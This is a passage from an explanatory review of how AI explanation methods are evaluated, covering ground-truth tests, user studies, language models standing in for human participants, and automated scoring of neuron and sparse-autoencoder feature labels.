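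A deletion score would not reveal this. Removing age makes the model's predictions worse, so the explanation that highlights age looks faithful. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that deletion scores share the weakness of the methods they are supposed to test. As a minimum requirement for many uses of feature attributions, they propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the prediction target. Many popular methods fail this requirement, including LIME and the usual gradient-based ones.

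Whether that failure matters depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know that the model uses age, while a doctor looking for signs of disease needs to know that age is not one. No single ranking of features can answer both questions, so a score can be right for the engineer and wrong for the doctor. Haufe and colleagues describe the requirement as necessary but not sufficient. It would not expose every bad model. For example, a heatmap that highlights a chest drain passes, because the drain is associated with the label "collapsed lung".

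They would have researchers begin by asking users what they need to know, for example in interviews, and then turn the answers into a precise problem. Researchers would next design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers, and then improve its robustness and its fit with human thinking. They admit that artificial data can't cover every situation a real model will meet, so passing such a test only partly validates a method. Failing is more informative, since a single clear counterexample can be enough to reject a method for a particular purpose.

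### Which tests can replace which?

When an explanation method fails a ground-truth test, that can be enough to reject the claim that it reveals how a model works, without a user study. For example, a hospital doesn't need to test whether radiologists understand a model better after seeing heatmaps that don't depend on the model. If the claim is only that the heatmaps help radiologists find collapsed lungs, a study may still be worth running, because a heatmap can usefully direct a doctor's attention even if it doesn't reflect how the model works.

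A ground-truth test and a user study can't replace each other. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, more than half the people who saw perfect heatmaps did not learn to predict the model accurately. People can also predict a model well while holding a false belief about what information it uses.

A computed score could reasonably replace repeated user studies of the same kind of explanation. Suppose a team has shown that, for one heatmap format and one task, raising overlap from 70% to 85% helps people predict what the model will do. The team could then use the score to choose between small revisions and test people again only when the format, task or users change. Nobody has yet shown such a link for the deletion scores that researchers commonly use on real models.

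Colin and colleagues estimate that evaluating one more heatmap method costs about $50 per task, so cost is a fairly weak reason to rely on scores alone, at least for tasks that lay people can do. Studies with radiologists would cost far more, which makes it more important to reject unfaithful methods before the experiment begins.

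## Can language models take the place of human participants?

A deletion score measures how well a heatmap reflects a model without anyone using the heatmap for a task. A *simulated participant* is a program that answers a user study in place of a person, so it at least attempts the user's task. In the hospital's case, it might look at a film and its heatmap and predict whether the X-ray model will flag the film. This would cost very little and wouldn't take up a radiologist's time.

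### Training a program to do the task

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a separate machine-learning model for each type of explanation. They first generated many examples of what a participant would see, such as a census record and its LIME scores, each with the correct answer to the study's question. Each model learned from some of its examples and then answered the question for the rest. If the model for one type of explanation does much better than the model for another, the first type probably contains more usable information.

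They compared the programs with people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 20 for each type of explanation. In one task, participants judged whether raising a feature's value would raise a model's output. In the other, they judged whether a model's training data had a fault, in this case missing ages filled in with the average age. Besides LIME, the researchers tested SHAP, another feature attribution method, and GAM, a type of model simple enough to display directly.

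| Task | Explanation | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The programs correctly identified the explanations that helped people, and correctly showed that LIME was useful for one task but not the other. They poorly predicted how much an explanation would help, since people scored far below 100%. Small differences between programs were also unreliable. For example, in the first task, the program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse.

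A third comparison used Hase and Bansal's census task, in which people predicted a model's outputs. LIME worked best for both the program and the people, but only the program saw the LIME scores for the case it had to predict. This probably made the output easy to work out, and the program reached 100% accuracy after 100 examples. Hase and Bansal had hidden the explanations in their forward test to prevent this.

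A trained program, like the ideal decision-maker in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, shows what someone could gain from the information, not what people will gain. In 2022, Rong and colleagues considered it unrealistic to replace people with such programs, because the programs leave out factors such as cognitive biases. Chen and colleagues also intended theirs only for choosing which explanations to test on people.

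### The first replication with language models

A language model can read the same instructions as a human participant, so it doesn't need training for each task. It can also fill in questionnaires. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne with seven language models. Participants saw an app's judgements about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe. The app explained each judgement either by its cause or by a counterfactual. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's judgements on new cases, and said how confident they were.

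For each of these three measures, the original analysis tested the effect of the topic, the type of explanation and the combination of the two, which gives nine results. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, each matched six of them. All the models did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence.

Six matches out of nine is not much for the best of seven models. If each match were a coin toss, a single model would get at least six about a quarter of the time, and the best of seven independent models would do so almost nine times in ten. The real chances are different because neither the nine results nor the models are independent. Qwen's match on all the prediction results is more encouraging, but the original paper may have been in the models' training data, as Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge. The result also depended on how they ran the models. For example,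 averaging several runs improved agreement with the human study in 11 of 14 cases.

### Five studies and fourteen models

Kenny and colleagues carried out a much larger test. They argue that researchers mainly need to know which explanation is best, so a simulated participant only has to rank the explanations correctly, not reproduce people's scores. They adapted five human studies, each with a different purpose, and ran them on 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

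They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d$ is the difference between an explanation's place in the human ranking and its place in the model's, and there are $n$ explanations with no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A perfect match scores 1 and a reversed ranking scores −1. With three explanations, a model that swaps two neighbours scores 0.5, even if the swap puts the best explanation second.

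| Purpose | The participant's task | Average correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Say how likely they are to watch a recommended film | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) |
| Teaching | Learn a rule from explained examples and apply it | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| Reliance | Judge whether someone earns over $50,000 | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Improving a model | Choose training data for a diabetes classifier | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) |
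| Recourse | Say whether they would follow advice on getting a loan | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) |
| All five | | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.67) |

The models' overall scores ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. More capable models did not reliably score higher. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.61, while GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model, scored 0.63.

The study on improving a model gave the least certain results. In the original, by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 70 healthcare professionals used a dashboard that described the training data, the model or both. Those who saw both did best, and those who saw only the model's details did worst. Results from two of the Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, each had a correlation of −0.5 with this ranking. Kenny and colleagues had a language model review 420 of the responses, and it flagged 21% as contradicting the figures in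 the prompt. The test set also had only 116 patients, so one extra correct prediction changes accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, enough to reorder dashboards that perform similarly.

The table leaves out another failure. In the reliance study's second task, working out someone's profession from a short biography, the language models were so accurate without help that advice and explanations could hardly improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues therefore kept this task out of their main results. That is reasonable, but the problem will probably get worse. A simulated participant is useful only if it needs the explanation about as much as a person would, and that will be true of fewer tasks as language models improve.

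### When a model preserves the ranking

Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which a model is sure to rank two explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the model's error, so that the model scores $\mu_i + \epsilon_i$. The order stays the same if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

For a model to rank two items in the same order as people do, the difference between its two errors has to be smaller than the gap between people's two scores. The errors themselves can be large if they are similar, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer.

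In the original teaching study, by Warren and colleagues, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. These invented errors show what could happen:

| Error with counterfactuals | Error with causes | Model's two scores | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 73.6% and 71.4% | Correct |
| +10 | +12 | 73.6% and 73.4% | Correct |
| +10 | +13 | 73.6% and 74.4% | Reversed |
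| +15 | +5 | 78.6% and 66.4% | Correct |

The condition does not hold in the last row, but the order is still correct because the errors happen to widen the gap. In the third row, three extra points of error on one explanation are enough to reverse the result.

Researchers can't check this condition in a new study without collecting the human scores they hoped to do without. The condition is also easiest to meet when the human gap is large, and a large gap takes few participants to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 17 people per group are enough to detect a 20-point gap with 80% power. Detecting a gap of 2.2 points would take over 1,000 people per group if scores varied as much as in Baer and colleagues' experiment. A substitute would save the most money when the gap is small, but that is also when the models' errors have to match most closely.

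The results fit this account. Across 26 pairs of explanations from four of the studies, more models put the two explanations in the right order when the difference between the two in the human results was larger (a correlation of 0.54), although many of the pairs overlap.

### How much the correlations prove

The teaching, reliance and model-improvement studies each compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking matches the human one perfectly one time in six and correlates positively with it half the time. Of the 42 correlations in these studies (14 models in three studies), 39 were positive. Luck could not explain that if the models were independent, but they were trained on similar text and given nearly identical prompts, so their results may not be independent. At the extreme, if all 14 behaved as one model, all three studies would give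 positive correlations by luck one time in eight. The engagement study is better evidence because it had six conditions, and a random ranking of six would reach a correlation of 0.76 only about one time in 20.

The intervals in the table also leave out uncertainty in the human ranking. They show only how much the results would vary if the researchers sampled the models' answers again. Some of the human differences were small, so a repeat of the original study might have produced a different ranking.

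Several of the tasks differed from the ones people had done. Warren and colleagues taught people about blood alcohol, which follows a well-known formula that the models had probably seen. Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an artificial rule about features named x1 to x5, and nobody knows how people would rank the explanations on that task. The prompt with counterfactuals also contained ten labelled cases, while the other two contained five, so the models could have done better with counterfactuals just from having more data. The materials for the film study no longer exist, so the researchers could use only the six of its 21 explanations that the original paper described.

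In the reliance study, the comparison condition had no AI advice, so the ranking reflects the effect of the advice as well as the effect of the explanations.

The loan study compared models with people only indirectly. Tominaga and colleagues had found that people were less willing to follow a plan that required bigger changes. Kenny and colleagues used different loan data to test whether this was also true of the models, and reported the strength of the relationship. The relationship was moderate in people, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 isn't necessarily more humanlike than one with 0.4. The average of the other four studies is 0.68.

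Memorization seems to be a smaller problem. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the film study's published ratings, its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.21). Small changes to prompt wording also made little difference, at least for GPT-5 mini in the teaching task, where the most common answer changed in only 2 of 150 cases.

A language model's answers to the same question vary because the software picks words partly at random. People's answers also vary because people differ in knowledge, attention and experience, so asking one model 100 times is not like asking 100 people. The differences between people can be a study's main result. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, perfect heatmaps helped some people a great deal and left others guessing, and repeated answers from one model might well miss a split like that. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 samples recover about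 93% of the orderings that a model gives with all its data. This shows that the model's ranking is stable, but not that it is correct.

Simulated participants would save the most money in studies of experts, but the evidence is weakest there, because only one of the five studies used professionals and it had the widest interval. Simple tests with lay people are already cheap, so there is less reason to replace those participants.

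Kenny and colleagues suggest using simulated participants alongside existing measures, and perhaps using them to choose which explanations to pilot with people, but they don't recommend replacing human tests. They advise researchers to compare explanations of clearly different types, include a condition with no explanation, and try models from several families. They warn that relying on models alone could favour explanations that work for models but not for the people affected.

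Hong and Roth's results give a good reason for that warning, since explanations helped a strong language model far more than they helped people.

### Simulated opinions

Kenny and colleagues cite work from outside explanation research in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat a large number of psychology experiments. The main effects usually matched those found with human participants, but the averages and the spread of answers often did not.

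*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of explanations. A language model wrote explanations for film recommendations, using different information each time. 216 people and 14 language models rated them from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as whether the explanation was satisfying or made the system more transparent.

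| What the writer had to work with | People's average | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be transparent, for a lay reader | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the user's viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Viewing history, for a lay reader | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The system's actual reason only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People and models ranked the same explanation last, and it was well behind the others. The other four were close together, and the models ranked first the one that people ranked fourth. The rank correlation is 0.4 for all five explanations and −0.2 without the worst one. We would expect this from the condition for preserving a ranking, since the models got the large gap right and the small ones wrong.

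The models' ratings also varied less than people's. The researchers picked some explanations that were written from the system's actual reason and on which the models largely agreed. The models' ratings of these had a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 1.26 for people's.

The worst-rated explanation was the only one of the five whose writer knew why the system had recommended the film. People's favourite came from a writer that knew nothing about the user or the system and so had to make something up. A perfect simulation of these participants would therefore have chosen an invented explanation too. Both people and models rated longer explanations higher, and the truthful ones were the shortest, at about 28 words. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking the facts separately, because neither people nor models could be relied on to notice false content.

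They also cite evidence that language models tend to favour answers from their own model family and options that come later in a list. People are unlikely to share the first bias, which matters when a language model has written some of the explanations.

### Automatic labels for internal features

Language models have already taken over much of the labelling and scoring of features inside other language models, which would take people decades.

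*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated both the writing and the testing of explanations for neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short label. Another copy of GPT-4 then used only the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token (a word or word fragment) in a set of passages. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. In effect, this is forward simulation with a language model as the participant and a single neuron as the model being explained.

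OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title, says most of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a label that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, add that people preferred higher-scoring labels, but that GPT-4 was worse than people at predicting a neuron's activity from a label.

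Later methods made the test simpler and cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to features found with sparse autoencoders and introduced two kinds of yes/no question. In *detection*, a language model reads the label and decides whether a sentence activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some of the words are marked, and the model decides whether those words activate the feature. For a feature about the "tight end" position in American football, the right answer is "yes" if "tight end" is marked and "no" if "about" is marked. It helps to use both kinds of question, because a label that names the right words but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

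Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200. EleutherAI, which developed the software, put the cost for 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the language model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier automatic methods. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a score used in SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. A language model writes a label for a feature and then predicts which of a new set of passages activate it, and the score is the share it gets right.

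Researchers have compared these automatic judges with people, but only on small samples. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5 mini judged the same 30 features, and their answers matched 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores for each feature had a correlation of only 0.74. Raw agreement can be high just because most answers are "no", so the correlation is a better guide to which features have good labels.

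In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated how plausible 40 automatic interpretations were. One researcher's verdicts matched the automatic score's in 38 cases and the other's in 37. The study claims only agreement about plausibility, and a plausible label can still be wrong about what the feature does.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested some of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons more strictly. It checked whether each neuron responded to all texts about the concept its label named and to no others, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal effect their labels implied.

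The tests may also be too easy to pass. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues them. Each passage that activated a feature was a 17-token excerpt, cut so that the strongest response nearly always fell on the ninth token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever that token was marked, without reading the label or the text, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the "yes" and "no" cases. The language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

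The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. With the marks in the "no" cases placed at random instead, the rule scored 88.0%. A different rule, which only counts the marks regardless of their position, scored 96.9%.

This doesn't mean the language models were using the shortcut, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the ninth-token rule was wrong. But a good score on such a test is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can do better.

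As part of the remedy, Chen uses shuffled labels as a kind of placebo explanation. On ordinary text cut at random places, one language model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the features' real activity when it had the right labels, and at 0.01 when the labels were shuffled. This difference showed that the labels contained real information, which the original score could not show. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get on the same items without using the label.
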